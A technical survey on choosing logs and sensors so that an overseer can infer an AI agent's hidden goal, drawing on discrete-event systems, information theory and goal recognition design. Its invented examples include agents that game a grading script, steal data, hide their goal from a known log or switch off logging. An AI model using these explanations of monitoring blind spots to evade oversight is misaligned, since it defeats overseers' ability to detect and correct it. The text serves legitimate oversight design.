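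*Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) compares six variants of opacity. Current-state opacity hides whether the system is in a secret state now, and initial-state opacity hides whether it started in one. Later events can expose an earlier state, so K-step opacity protects the secret for K further observations and infinite-step opacity protects it permanently. Of the other two, one hides particular pairs of starting and final states, and the other hides particular sequences of events. For a goal that never changes, initial-state and current-state opacity are equivalent, because an agent that has the goal now also had it at the start. Balun and Masopust show how to convert a problem about any of the six variants into one about any other in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

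*Secure Your Intention* (2020) defines another variant, pre-opacity, which concerns plans. Under it, an observer can never predict a visit to a secret state a certain number of steps ahead. An overseer who wants to stop an agent before it does damage needs something close to the opposite, which Yin (2019) calls prognosability in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*. In a prognosable system, the observer can always predict a fault before it happens, with no false alarms.

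### The two-copy test

To find out whether a log will always reveal a hidden fact, one can search for a counterexample, which is a pair of runs that differ in that fact but leave the same record for ever. Yin describes a standard method that runs two copies of the automaton side by side. For goals, it works as follows:

1. Start one copy as an agent with goal G1 and the other as an agent with G2.
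2. If both copies can perform the same recorded event, let them perform it together.
3. If either copy can perform an unrecorded event, let it do so alone.
4. List every pair of states that the two copies can reach in this way.
5. Look for a loop, meaning a series of moves that returns to an earlier pair.

A loop means that the two agents can produce identical records indefinitely. Without a loop, the matching runs must end, and the next entry reveals the goal. The method assumes that the agents never stop acting and never act endlessly without leaving an entry.

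In an invented version of the coding agent example, the agent works through tasks one after another. An agent that wants working software (G1) edits the code, runs the tests, and then reads the grading script to see how its work will be marked. An agent that wants the grade (G2) reads the grading script first, then edits the code and runs the tests. The log records edits and tests but not reads.

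| Move | New log entry | G1 agent's next event | G2 agent's next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | edit | read |
| G2 agent reads | none | edit | edit |
| Both edit | edit | test | test |
| Both test | test | read | read |
| G1 agent reads | none | edit | read |

The last row is the same as the first, so the test has found a loop. Both agents can produce "edit, test, edit, test" for as long as they work, and the overseer will never learn which one is running.

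If the log also records file reads, its first entry reveals the goal. At the start, the G1 agent can only edit and the G2 agent can only read. Both moves are recorded and they differ, so the search stops at once. A daily total of file reads would not have helped, because both agents read the script once per task and only the order of their actions differs.

The new log also has to start at the right moment. If the overseer turns it on partway through the work, the G1 agent may be about to read the script after finishing one task, while the G2 agent may be about to read it before beginning another. Both then produce "read, edit, test" over and over. As with the agent on the line, the log lacks the starting point. If the overseer also logs the start of each task, they can identify the goal by the third entry at the latest, no matter when the log begins.

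Entries can sometimes be much vaguer than this. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) considers observers who notice that one of several events has happened but can't tell which. Suppose the log shows both reads and edits as "file accessed". If it covers the work from the beginning, you can still tell the two agents apart at the second entry, where the G1 agent runs a test and the G2 agent accesses another file.

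### Sensors that switch on during a run

A fixed log records the same event types throughout a run. An observer can often record less by choosing what to watch next based on what has happened so far. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) gives the example of a machine in which a fault has occurred if event *a* happens and then event *b*. A fixed observer must watch for both events all the time, while a dynamic observer watches only for *a* until it happens and then only for *b*. The dynamic observer finds the same faults with half the energy.

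A clock can further reduce how much the observer has to watch. In an example from Cassez, an observer without a clock watches for event a and then must watch for both b and c. With a clock, it watches for b if a came within two time units and for c if a came later, so it never has to watch for more than one event at a time.

Cassez and Tripakis find switching rules by treating the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses which events to watch. The other chooses which events occur, and tries to keep a faulty run and a fault-free run consistent with the same observations until more than k steps after the fault. The first player's winning strategies are exactly the switching rules that detect every fault within k steps.

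An overseer might apply this to AI agents by recording only the names of opened files at first, then storing full contents once an agent enters the folder with the grading script. But a switching rule depends more on the model than a fixed log does. If someone later thinks of a third goal the agent might have had, a broad fixed log may still contain the evidence, while the switching rule may have left it out because it was irrelevant to the first two.

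Switching can also protect privacy. Sensors often transmit what they collect, and an intruder may intercept it (Yin, 2026, *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*). Researchers have therefore designed switching rules that let the system's operator distinguish the states that matter while keeping a secret opaque to the intruder.

### How much computation the answers take

The two-copy test can check in polynomial time whether a given log makes a fault diagnosable. An automaton with 30 states, for example, has at most 900 pairs. Checking opacity is harder. A single pair of matching runs is enough to show that a log doesn't reliably reveal a goal, but showing that it never reveals the goal requires a matching run without the goal for every run with it. The usual method tracks the set of all states consistent with the record so far, and 30 states can form about a billion sets. Opacity checking is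 PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time. Balun and Masopust show that it remains PSPACE-complete with only two recorded event types. With one, initial-state opacity becomes easy to check.

These complexity results apply to checking a design in advance. Reading an actual log takes less computation, since updating the set of possible states after each entry takes only polynomial time.

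Cassez compares the cost of designing observers for ordinary automata and for timed automata, whose behaviour depends on how long things take:

| Question | Ordinary automaton | Timed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given set of event types always reveal the fault? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| What is the smallest set that does? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Which switching rules do? | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time, if the observer's clocks are limited |
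| Which switching rule is cheapest? | Doubly exponential time | At least doubly exponential; Cassez could not show that any algorithm works |

Doubly exponential time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, so computing the best switching rule is feasible only for very small systems. Checking an existing rule is much easier, and for ordinary automata it again takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete but can still be practical. A log with 20 optional event types has about a million possible configurations, and a computer can run the two-copy test on each if the automaton is small.

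The problem gets harder when several automata run together, as a team of agents might. Masopust and Yin (2017) prove in *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* that checking opacity then becomes EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially. The problem falls back to PSPACE-complete if every unrecorded event is private to one component. This gives some reason to prioritize recording the messages agents send one another over what each does alone, though the theorem concerns how hard the analysis is, not how much the messages reveal.

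### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

In the original coding example, both agents open the grading script in some runs and not in others. The two-copy test therefore finds a loop, and the goal isn't diagnosable, even though the agents open the script at different rates and an overseer who saw enough runs would be almost certain of the goal. The test gives the same answer for a log of final test results, which never helps identify the goal, so an overseer choosing between the two logs needs to take probabilities into account.

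Masopust and Yin discuss a weaker requirement called A-diagnosability, under which the probability of detecting a fault approaches one as the run continues. Bollig's fourth system would meet this requirement if, for instance, the signal had a 10% chance of changing at each step after the error. No fixed number of steps would guarantee detection, but the chance of waiting more than 50 steps would be about 0.5%. Even A-diagnosability requires the observer to become certain eventually, and the grading-script log never makes that possible.

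Language models have too many possible states to list, let alone pairs of states. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats the text in a model's context window as its state. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a window of 1,024 tokens, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 4,800 states.

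Liu and colleagues proved that the state of such a model is observable if the observer sees all the text, because the text is the state. If the provider adds a hidden prompt, the state generally isn't observable. The researchers tested 100 one-token hidden prompts, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Even after 100 tokens of output, up to 35% of the hidden prompts gave identical text in GPT-2, and up to 20% did in LLaMA-2-7B. When they added a user prompt optimised to expose the differences, the largest group of hidden prompts with identical output in GPT-2 fell to about 1%. One-token prompts are a severe test, since a page of instructions would normally affect the output far more. An overseer can avoid the problem by storing the system prompt. But this kind of observability doesn't extend to a goal the model acquired in training, which is in its weights and not in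 the text.

In practice, an overseer would have to write a much smaller automaton by hand, with events such as "edit" and "test". Bollig calls such a simplified model a gray box, and warns that it may include behaviour the real system could never produce. It may also omit behaviour the system does produce. In the example above, the first log entry is enough to identify the goal only because no G1 agent in the model reads the grading script before editing. A real G1 agent might read it first out of curiosity, or to hide its goal because it knows what the log records.

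The verdict "this log always reveals the goal" therefore deserves less trust than the opposite verdict, because relying on it means believing that the model includes everything an agent with either goal might do. A loop shows that the log can't guarantee to reveal the goal, provided the overseer can imagine real agents behaving as they do in its two runs. The rest of the model can be crude, because adding more behaviour to it can't remove those runs.

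## Choosing what to record on a limited budget

An overseer can rarely store everything. Each field in a log takes up space and someone's time to read, and it may also slow the agent down or expose private data. The overseer therefore needs the fields that best separate the goal hypotheses at a total cost within some budget. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, state this kind of problem as

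maximise F(A), subject to c(A) ≤ L

where A is the chosen set of observations, F(A) is their usefulness, c(A) is their cost and L is the budget. Their main example is a building with wireless temperature sensors, where each reading uses battery power. They assume that costs simply add up. That suits storage better than privacy, since two harmless fields can identify a customer when someone combines them.

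### Three measures of usefulness

The best choice depends on what F measures. Suppose the coding agent might have a third goal, copying the customer's data to an outside server (G3). The overseer assigns a probability of 60% to working software (G1), 35% to a passing grade (G2) and 5% to data theft (G3), and has the budget for only one of three logs. After each run, the overseer either accepts the work or investigates. Investigating causes a loss of 1 unit whatever the goal. Accepting the work causes no loss under G1, a loss of 1 unit under G2 and a loss of 10 units under G3. All these numbers are invented.

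| Log and event | G1 | G2 | G3 | Average information | Smallest gap between two goals | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File log: agent opened the grading script | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.20 bits | 0 points | 0.85 |
| Network log: agent contacted an unknown server | 2% | 2% | 80% | 0.15 bits | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Edit log: agent wrote its own tests | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0.04 bits | 20 points | 0.72 |

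A different log comes first on each measure. The file log has the most mutual information with the goal, but it never changes the overseer's decision. With no log, the overseer does best to accept all the work, at an expected loss of 0.85. If the file log shows that the agent opened the grading script, accepting has an expected loss of 0.95, which is still lower than the loss from investigating. The network log is less informative because it only helps identify an unlikely goal, but that goal carries the highest loss, and investigating every contact with an unknown server cuts the expected loss to 0.50. The edit log is the only one that separates every pair of goals, though only weakly.

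Expected loss is closest to what the overseer cares about, but it requires a number for the harm from each mistake. Average information requires only a prior, but it treats all mistakes alike. Looking at the worst pair of goals requires neither a prior nor estimates of harm. This helps if the overseer doesn't trust the prior, but the choice may depend on two goals that nobody needs to tell apart. Work on sensor placement in planning problems uses a similar measure, worst-case distinctiveness, which is the most steps an agent can take before revealing its goal.

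In *Submodular Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties*, Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2024) assign a penalty to each possible confusion between hypotheses. They then find which hypotheses a record would leave indistinguishable from the true one, and take the largest penalty among them as the worst case. Mistaking a drone for a bird, for example, can carry a higher penalty than the reverse. In simulations with ten types of aircraft, they set strict limits on misidentifying fighters and drones and looser limits for passenger planes and gliders. An overseer could likewise tolerate confusion between two harmless goals but reject any log that would leave data theft indistinguishable from honest work.

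*Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) also allows for some of the chosen sources failing or being disabled by an attacker. The designer then picks the set that keeps misclassification penalties lowest after the most damaging loss of sources. A capable AI agent might switch off a log itself, so an overseer may want two separate logs that can each reveal data theft, even if one would be enough in normal conditions.

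### When one record is better for every purpose

Some comparisons between records don't depend on the measure. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one record is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) describes adding noise as passing the output of one information channel through a further channel.

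Suppose the logging software saves space by dropping half of the file log's entries at random. Anyone with the complete log could produce the thinner one by flipping a coin for each entry, so the complete log is at least as good, whatever the prior and however serious the mistakes are. With G1 and G2 at even odds, dropping half the entries cuts the average information from 0.21 bits to 0.09. Summaries, redacted copies and daily totals also rank no higher than the log they came from. But this ranking ignores the effort of reading and assumes unlimited computation, so a good summary may still serve a real overseer better.

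Most pairs of records have no such ranking. For example, a tamper log shows whether the agent edited the grading script, which happens in no runs under G1 and 30% of runs under G2. If the two goals are equally likely, the tamper log provides 0.17 bits of mutual information and lets the overseer guess correctly 65% of the time, compared with 0.21 bits and 75% for the file log. But a recorded edit proves that the agent wants the grade, which the file log can never do. An overseer who would withdraw an agent only on proof should therefore choose the tamper log.

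One record can have more mutual information than another for every possible prior and still be worse for some decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses such cases. An overseer who knows which decisions the record will support should therefore also compare candidate records on those decisions.

### Greedy selection

With ten candidate fields, there are 1,024 possible logs, and a computer can score them all. With 100 candidates and room for ten, there are about 17 trillion. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty log and repeatedly adds whichever field raises the log's score the most. Choosing ten fields from 100 this way requires scoring fewer than 1,000 logs.

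This works well if returns diminish, a property called submodularity. A measure F is submodular if adding a field to a small log always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger log that contains the small one:

F(A ∪ X) − F(A) ≥ F(A′ ∪ X) − F(A′), whenever A ⊂ A′

George Nemhauser and co-workers proved in 1978 that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%. Suppose the best log has L fields. Adding all of them to the current log would close the gap to the optimum. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one field closes 1/L of the gap or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After L steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/L)^L of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

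The guarantee requires that extra fields never reduce the score, which is true of mutual information because it is an average. Returns must also diminish as fields are added. Krause and Guestrin prove that they do for mutual information if the fields are independent given what the observer wants to infer. Here, that means knowing one field doesn't help you predict another once you know the agent's goal. The overseer must also be able to calculate the score, which requires knowing how often an agent with each goal would take each action. A wrong guess about those frequencies can do more damage than the 37% shortfall the guarantee allows.

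The 63% guarantee also requires every field to use the same amount of the budget. When they don't, the algorithm can choose the field with the largest gain per unit of budget, but to keep the guarantee it has to repeat the procedure from every possible set of three fields. For 100 fields, that takes on the order of ten billion calculations instead of ten thousand. A simpler method guarantees about 32%. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless P = NP.

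Choosing the observations that are hardest to predict is a common but unreliable shortcut. In a sensor network, it tends to put sensors around the edge of the area, where part of their range is wasted on ground outside it. In a software log, it would favour recording a random session number, which is very hard to predict but gives no information about the agent's goal.

Greedy selection has no such guarantee for the worst pair of hypotheses. Suppose the overseer can keep two of the three logs in the table and measures each pair's gap on whichever log separates the pair better. The greedy algorithm takes the edit log first, because the other two score zero by themselves. It then adds the file log, which gives a smallest gap of 40 points, but the file and network logs together would have given 50. *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016) gives an example where greedy selection does far worse.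 The task is to choose two members of a network to spread influence when the model of how it spreads is uncertain. The greedy algorithm scored 0.038, while a better method scored 0.985.

One remedy is to cap the scores. To find the cheapest set that meets their penalty limits, Bhargav and colleagues add up the scores for all the hypotheses, counting each only up to the required level. If the overseer caps each pair's gap at 50 points and adds up the three capped gaps, the file log and the network log score 100 each and the edit log scores 80. The greedy algorithm then finds the best two logs. *Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) studies the worst-case problem for sensors with different costs.

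*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) points out that expected loss doesn't have diminishing returns either, because several observations may be needed to justify changing a decision. If an overseer starts with a 5% suspicion that the agent wants the grade and will act only above 50%, one run's file log is useless on its own because it can't raise the suspicion that far. But if the agent opens the grading script in two runs, the suspicion reaches 65%.

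### Fields that are useful only together

Greedy selection can also fail when the objective is mutual information. Suppose the customer's request in each task tells the agent whether the software should round prices up or down, and the two are equally common. As a test, the company tells the agent that the grading script rewards rounding the other way. An agent that wants working software follows the request, and an agent that wants the grade follows the scoring rule. The overseer can record only two of three fields: the file log, the scoring rule the agent was told, and the direction it rounded.

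Whichever goal the agent has, the scoring rule favours rounding up in half the tasks and the agent rounds up in half the tasks, so the rule and the action each provide 0 bits about the goal on their own. Together they identify the goal, which provides 1 bit if the two goals are equally likely. The agent wants the grade if its action matches the rule, and working software if it doesn't.

The greedy algorithm picks the file log first because it provides 0.21 bits. Neither of the other fields then adds anything by itself, assuming that the rule doesn't affect how often the agent opens the grading script. The algorithm ends with 0.21 of the 1 bit available, far below the 63% guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply because the fields aren't independent given the goal: if you know the goal and the rule, you can predict the action. Krause and Guestrin's counterexample has the same structure, with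 two random bits and a third that shows whether they differ.

Someone who tests the fields of an existing log one at a time and deletes those that don't predict the goal would likewise delete both the rule and the action. The method of Bhargav and colleagues would also miss the pair, because it assumes that sources are independent and so treats two hypotheses as indistinguishable whenever no single source can distinguish them.

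Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, study a related problem in which an experimenter chooses each test after seeing the results of earlier ones. They show that choosing the most informative test each time can require far more tests than the best strategy, because some tests are more informative together than separately. Their alternative starts with detailed hypotheses, which here would specify both the goal and the scoring rule. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses with different goals, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An observation cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.

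In the rounding example there are four detailed hypotheses and four edges. Learning the scoring rule cuts three of the edges, so it scores 75%, and the action then cuts the last one. The file log scores 74.5%, so this method finds the right pair, but only narrowly. The method would also give 75% to an irrelevant coin flip if the detailed hypotheses included its result, so someone has to exclude irrelevant fields first. Golovin and colleagues tested a faster version on people choosing between gambles, to find which of several economic theories best described each person. It usually did better than choosing by information gain.

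Another approach is to consider fields in bundles. Feldman and Izsak (2014), in *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*, count how many other fields can raise a given field's value. If the largest count is d, their algorithm guarantees at least a fraction 1 − e^(−1/(d+1)) of the best possible value when every field uses the same amount of the budget. That is 63% for d = 0, 39% for d = 1 and 28% for d = 2. The running time can grow exponentially with d, so the method suits logs in which each field's value depends on only a few others.

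The simplest solution is for the overseer to treat an action and its context as a single field. Together, the scoring rule and the action provide 0.5 bits per field, so even a greedy algorithm would choose them over the file log. The context also often takes little storage, because a company that uses the same scoring rule for thousands of runs can save it once and note in each run which version applied.

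### How many runs the overseer needs

Even a well-chosen log may need several runs to settle the question. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives an estimate of how many:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the distribution of records under the true goal and Q is the distribution under a rival. The divergence is the average amount that one run adds to the log odds of the true goal over the rival, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

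For the file log, a run in which the agent opens the grading script adds ln(60/10), or 1.79, to the log-odds of G2 over G1. A run in which it doesn't open the script subtracts 0.81. If G2 is true, each run adds an average of 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.75 nats, in favour of G2. If G1 is true, each run adds an average of about 0.55 nats in favour of G1. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or 4.6 nats, which is roughly 6 independent runs if the agent wants the grade and 8 if it wants working software. If G2 is true, an overseer who starts out thinking it is 5% likely needs about 10 runs to reach 99 to 1 in its favour.

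These are averages, and luck matters a lot with so few runs. If the agent wants the grade, the chance that the odds have reached 99 to 1 after exactly six runs is only 54%. An overseer who must fix the number of runs in advance needs 19 for a 95% chance of reaching those odds. It is more efficient to continue only until the odds are high enough. The runs must also be independent, so ten attempts at the same task may provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of ten different tasks.

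Greater certainty takes relatively few extra runs. *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) proves that the expected number of observations in its methods grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable error rate. Raising the odds of a correct identification from 99 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1 therefore only doubles the expected number of runs. But when every possible entry can occur under either goal, no procedure with a finite expected number of runs can reduce the chance of error to zero. This limit follows from a bound in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026).

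With more than two hypotheses, the closest rival determines how long the overseer has to wait. *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) treats the choice of experiments as a game in which the experimenter divides the runs between experiments and an opponent picks the rival hardest to rule out. Suppose the agent wants working software and the overseer can switch on only one of the three logs in the table at a time. The best plan is to use the file log in 73% of runs and the network log in 27%. The evidence against each rival then grows by 0.40 nats per run, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 against each takes about 11 runs. This plan never uses the edit log, even though that log was the best choice for the worst pair when the overseer had to pick one log permanently.

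More runs can also make it possible to rank records that can't be ranked for a single run. For two hypotheses, *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that, with rare exceptions, one record is better for every decision in large samples exactly when it has higher Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes Kullback-Leibler divergence. The file log and the tamper log still can't be ranked. The tamper log is better if the agent wants the grade, because one entry proves that it does. If the agent wants working software, the file log is better, because it provides 0.55 nats per run and the tamper log provides only 0.36.

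### A simulated sensor network

*IMAS2* (Shi, Suttle and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) contains the most direct test of these ideas on hidden goals. In its simulation, a robot moves through a grid of 100 squares with obstacles, starting at a random square in the first column. The robot is equally likely to be benign, in which case it heads for the normal goal, or adversarial, in which case it heads for a second goal. The observer can place sensors at five of nine possible locations to work out which type of robot it is.

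Each sensor can look in one of four diagonal directions at a time. If the robot is in view, the sensor has a 50% chance of reporting the robot's exact position. Otherwise it reports nothing. The observer must decide where to put each sensor and where it should look, and there are infinitely many possible rules for choosing where to look.

The algorithm chooses one sensor at a time:

1. For each unused location, train a small neural network that decides where the sensor looks next, based on what it has seen so far. The aim is to minimise the remaining entropy of the robot's type, given the reports of all the sensors.
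2. Add the location and looking rule that reduce the entropy most.
3. Keep those fixed and repeat until there are five sensors.

The observer started with 1 bit of uncertainty. Sensor 4, chosen first, reduced it to 0.78 bits, and adding sensor 2 reduced it to 0.6. Shi and colleagues then added sensors 8, 6 and 3, in that order, which brought it to 0.367. The algorithm chose all five sensors near the goals and none near the start, which makes sense because both types of robot start in the same places and their routes separate only later. In 400 test runs, the observer correctly identified 164 of 193 benign robots (85%) and 190 of 207 adversarial ones (92%), or about 88% overall.

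Wider views and more predictable movement both reduced the remaining entropy. With five sensors and a wide view, it was about 0.09 bits when the robot always moved as intended and 0.24 when it sometimes slipped sideways. With three sensors, the figures were 0.32 and 0.43. However, the algorithm also had fewer locations to choose from with three sensors, so the number of sensors may not explain the whole difference.

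The comparison with other methods is less convincing. With a robot that sometimes slipped, IMAS² reached 86.0% accuracy. A random set of sensors reached 70.7%, a fixed set reached 75.5%, and the set that covered the most area did almost as well as IMAS², at 84.1%. But the other three sets used a different training method for the looking rules, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better locations. The paper also reports an entropy of 0.493 for IMAS² with a wide view in this comparison, but 0.24 elsewhere for what seem to be the same conditions.

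The paper's 63% guarantee doesn't cover this experiment, because it applies to inferring the robot's path. Shi and colleagues leave a guarantee for the robot's hidden type to future work. Their theorem also requires that the gains shrink slowly, with each at most 1.2 times the next when there are five sensors. Here the second sensor added 0.18 bits and the last three together added only 0.23, so the gains shrank much faster than the theorem allows. The experiment is still useful evidence that greedy selection can find sensors that are informative about a hidden goal, in a small world where the observer knows both possible goals and how the robot pursues them.

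### When the overseer acts on the record

Choosing observations becomes much harder if someone has to act on them during the run. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) study partially observable Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker sees only an observation of each state. They ask whether, given a limit on the number of different observations, some observation function lets the decision-maker keep the expected cost below a threshold. They prove that this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

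Small cases can still be easy. In one of their examples, the decision-maker starts at a random square of a three-by-three grid and must reach a corner. With a sensor on every square, this takes 2.25 steps on average. Two well-placed sensors give the same average, because the decision-maker can move down from squares with a sensor and right from all others. If the two sensors are badly placed, the average rises to 2.75.

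The undecidability comes from strategies that can use an unlimited history of observations. If the decision-maker can respond only to the current observation, and always in the same way, the problem becomes NP-complete. If the response can be partly random, the problem is harder but still decidable. An overseer who uses only rules of the simplest kind, such as "pause the agent whenever it opens the grading script", therefore avoids the undecidable case. So does an overseer who reads finished logs of limited length, since there are only finitely many logs to compare. As with minimal sensor sets for automata, the calculation may still take too long for a large system.

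### When the true goal is missing from the list

All these methods choose fields that separate the goals on a list, and most assume that the true goal is on that list. Suppose the overseer lists only working software and the passing grade, but the agent wants to steal data. Contact with unknown servers is equally rare under both listed goals, so every criterion leaves out the network log. The file log shows the agent opening the grading script in 10% of runs, as often as an honest agent would. After about eight runs, the overseer is 99% sure that the agent wants working software, and further runs increase this confidence.

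The record can sometimes show that the agent's real goal is missing from the list. Suppose an agent only wants to finish quickly and opens the grading script in 40% of runs to see how little work it can do. That frequency matches neither G1's 10% nor G2's 60%, but it shifts the odds towards G2 by 0.23 nats per run. After 20 runs with eight openings, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of grade-seeking. An agent that wanted the grade would open the script eight times or fewer in about 6% of cases, so the overseer has little reason to doubt the list yet. After 100 runs with 40 openings, the mismatch is obvious. The overseer should therefore check whether the leading hypothesis predicts the record well, as well as whether it does better than its rivals.

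*Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) lets the observer declare the evidence inconclusive, for situations where naming the wrong hypothesis is much worse than naming none. This option helps when the evidence is weak, but an overseer who looks only at the odds would have no reason to use it when they favor one hypothesis 99 to 1.

Part of the budget is worth spending on fields that the list doesn't call for, since they can reveal unlisted goals. One way is to record everything in a random 1% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about ten would then have full records. If the data thief contacts an unknown server in 80% of its runs, about eight of those records would show the contact. The agent must not know which runs are fully recorded.

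## Placing sensors to reveal goals in planning problems

An overseer who may have to stop an agent needs to identify its goal from the record before the agent gets far. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) turned this into a design problem. Before any agent acts, the designer looks for changes to the environment or the sensors that will make every agent reveal its goal early.

Their measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while the record still fits more than one goal. In their example, passengers enter an airport hall in the middle of one side, and the gates for domestic and international flights are in the two far corners. Each gate is four steps ahead and two steps to one side. A passenger on a shortest route can walk straight ahead for four steps before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. One barrier directly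 in front of the entrance reduces it to 0, because passengers must then turn at once, and a passenger who has turned left can't reach the right-hand gate by a shortest route. The barrier doesn't slow anyone down, since both gates are still six steps away.

The barrier works only if passengers never waste a step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, also consider passengers who may take up to two more steps than necessary. For these passengers, the worst-case distinctiveness is 6, with or without the barrier. A passenger can step right, walk the length of the hall, step back to the middle, and still reach either gate with no more than two extra steps. Reducing the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 now takes three barriers.

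Allowing the agent spare steps can matter more than gaps in the record. In the 2019 paper's intrusion-detection problems, the worst case averaged 1.1 steps when the observer saw every action and the agent had no spare steps. Making some actions invisible raised the average to 3.5. Giving the agent three spare steps, with every action visible, raised it to 4.9.

### Actions that leave no record

*Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) extended the method to partial records. In its example, a truck starts at place 1 with parcels A and B, and parcel C is waiting at place 2. The agent always uses a shortest plan. Under the one-way goal, the truck must leave A at place 2 and take B and C to place 3. Under the round-trip goal, it must take A to place 3 and bring C back to place 1.

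If the observer sees everything, the worst-case distinctiveness is 1. Both plans can start by loading A, but the agent then loads B if it has the one-way goal and drives off if it has the round-trip goal. If a roof hides all loading and unloading, the observer sees the truck drive from place 1 to place 2 and on to place 3 under either goal. An agent with the one-way goal can therefore complete all eight of its actions without revealing its goal. An agent with the round-trip goal completes five actions before it reveals its goal by starting to drive back. While the truck stays at place 3, the observer can't tell whether it has finished or is still unloading.

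A single sensor that records the loading of B brings the worst case from 8 back to 1. If the truck drives off and the sensor hasn't recorded B being loaded, the truck must have the round-trip goal. A sensor that records the loading of A would be useless, since both plans include that action. A sensor that records the unloading of A at place 2 would help, but only after four actions.

To compute the measure, Keren and colleagues convert each pair of goals into one ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve:

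1. Make two copies of the agent and its surroundings, one for each goal, starting from the same state.
2. At first, the copies must perform every recordable action together, but either copy may perform unrecorded actions alone.
3. At any point, the planner may insert a free action called "expose". After it, each copy completes its plan separately.
4. Each action costs 1 per copy, with a small discount ε for every action the first copy takes before "expose".

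The solution with the lowest total postpones exposure as long as possible. The truck's shortest plans for the two goals have eight and seven actions, and the first copy can take all eight of its actions before exposure, so the total is 15 − 8ε. Swapping the copies gives 15 − 5ε. The larger number of discounted actions, 8, is the worst-case distinctiveness. The discount must be small enough that no detour lowers the total. With more than two goals, the software repeats the calculation for every ordered pair. The method resembles the two-copy test for diagnosability, but it measures how long two records can match instead of looking for a loop.

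The solution also identifies the plan that stays ambiguous longest, which narrows the choice of sensors. Keren and colleagues prove that a new sensor can't reduce the worst case unless it records an action on one of the longest ambiguous paths. Their algorithm therefore tries adding sensors for the unrecorded actions on the path it has found, recomputing the measure after each addition, until it has used up the budget. It can also remove actions, as the airport barrier does, provided that no goal becomes harder to reach. Searching through combinations of changes is slower than greedy selection, but the greedy guarantee doesn't cover worst-case measures.

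### What four sensors achieved

The 2016 experiments used 1,776 pairs of goals from four standard planning domains. Keren and colleagues made a random share of the actions invisible and then allowed four changes. The table gives the average worst-case distinctiveness when 20% of the actions were invisible.

| Domain | No changes | Four sensors added | Four actions removed | Any four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
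| Grid navigation | 11.10 | 10.91 | 11.10 | 10.91 |
| Grid+ | 3.84 | 3.35 | 2.92 | 2.60 |
| Block words | 2.82 | 2.67 | 2.45 | 2.15 |
| Logistics | 4.10 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.47 |

These gains from sensors are modest, partly because random gaps did limited damage. In grid navigation, the average was already 10.36 with every action visible. Some runs hit the 30-minute limit, so the averages probably cover different sets of problems and need to be compared with caution. With four sensors, Grid+ averages 3.35, below the 3.45 for a complete record, and by the paper's theorem sensors alone can't achieve that on the same problems. In logistics, the software solved only a fifth of the problems at this level.

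A more informative test hid all loading and unloading in a set of logistics problems modelled on the truck example. This raised the average from 3.77 to 4.87. Adding four sensors lowered it to 3.9, reversing almost 90% of the increase. Sensor placement matters most when the hidden actions are the ones that distinguish the goals.

The 2019 paper repeated the comparison in eight domains. With some actions invisible and a budget of four, adding sensors reduced the average worst case more than removing actions did in every domain. In the intrusion-detection problems, sensors reduced the worst case by 1.73 steps on average, while removing actions didn't reduce it at all. This is encouraging for anyone who can add to a log but can't restrict what the agent does.

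### Vague and unreliable sensors

A sensor may be vague, recording several actions as the same entry, or noisy, sometimes recording an action wrongly, so that it leaves different entries on different occasions. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, model both by giving each action a set of entries it might leave. They prove that refining a sensor, so that it confuses fewer actions, never increases the worst-case distinctiveness.

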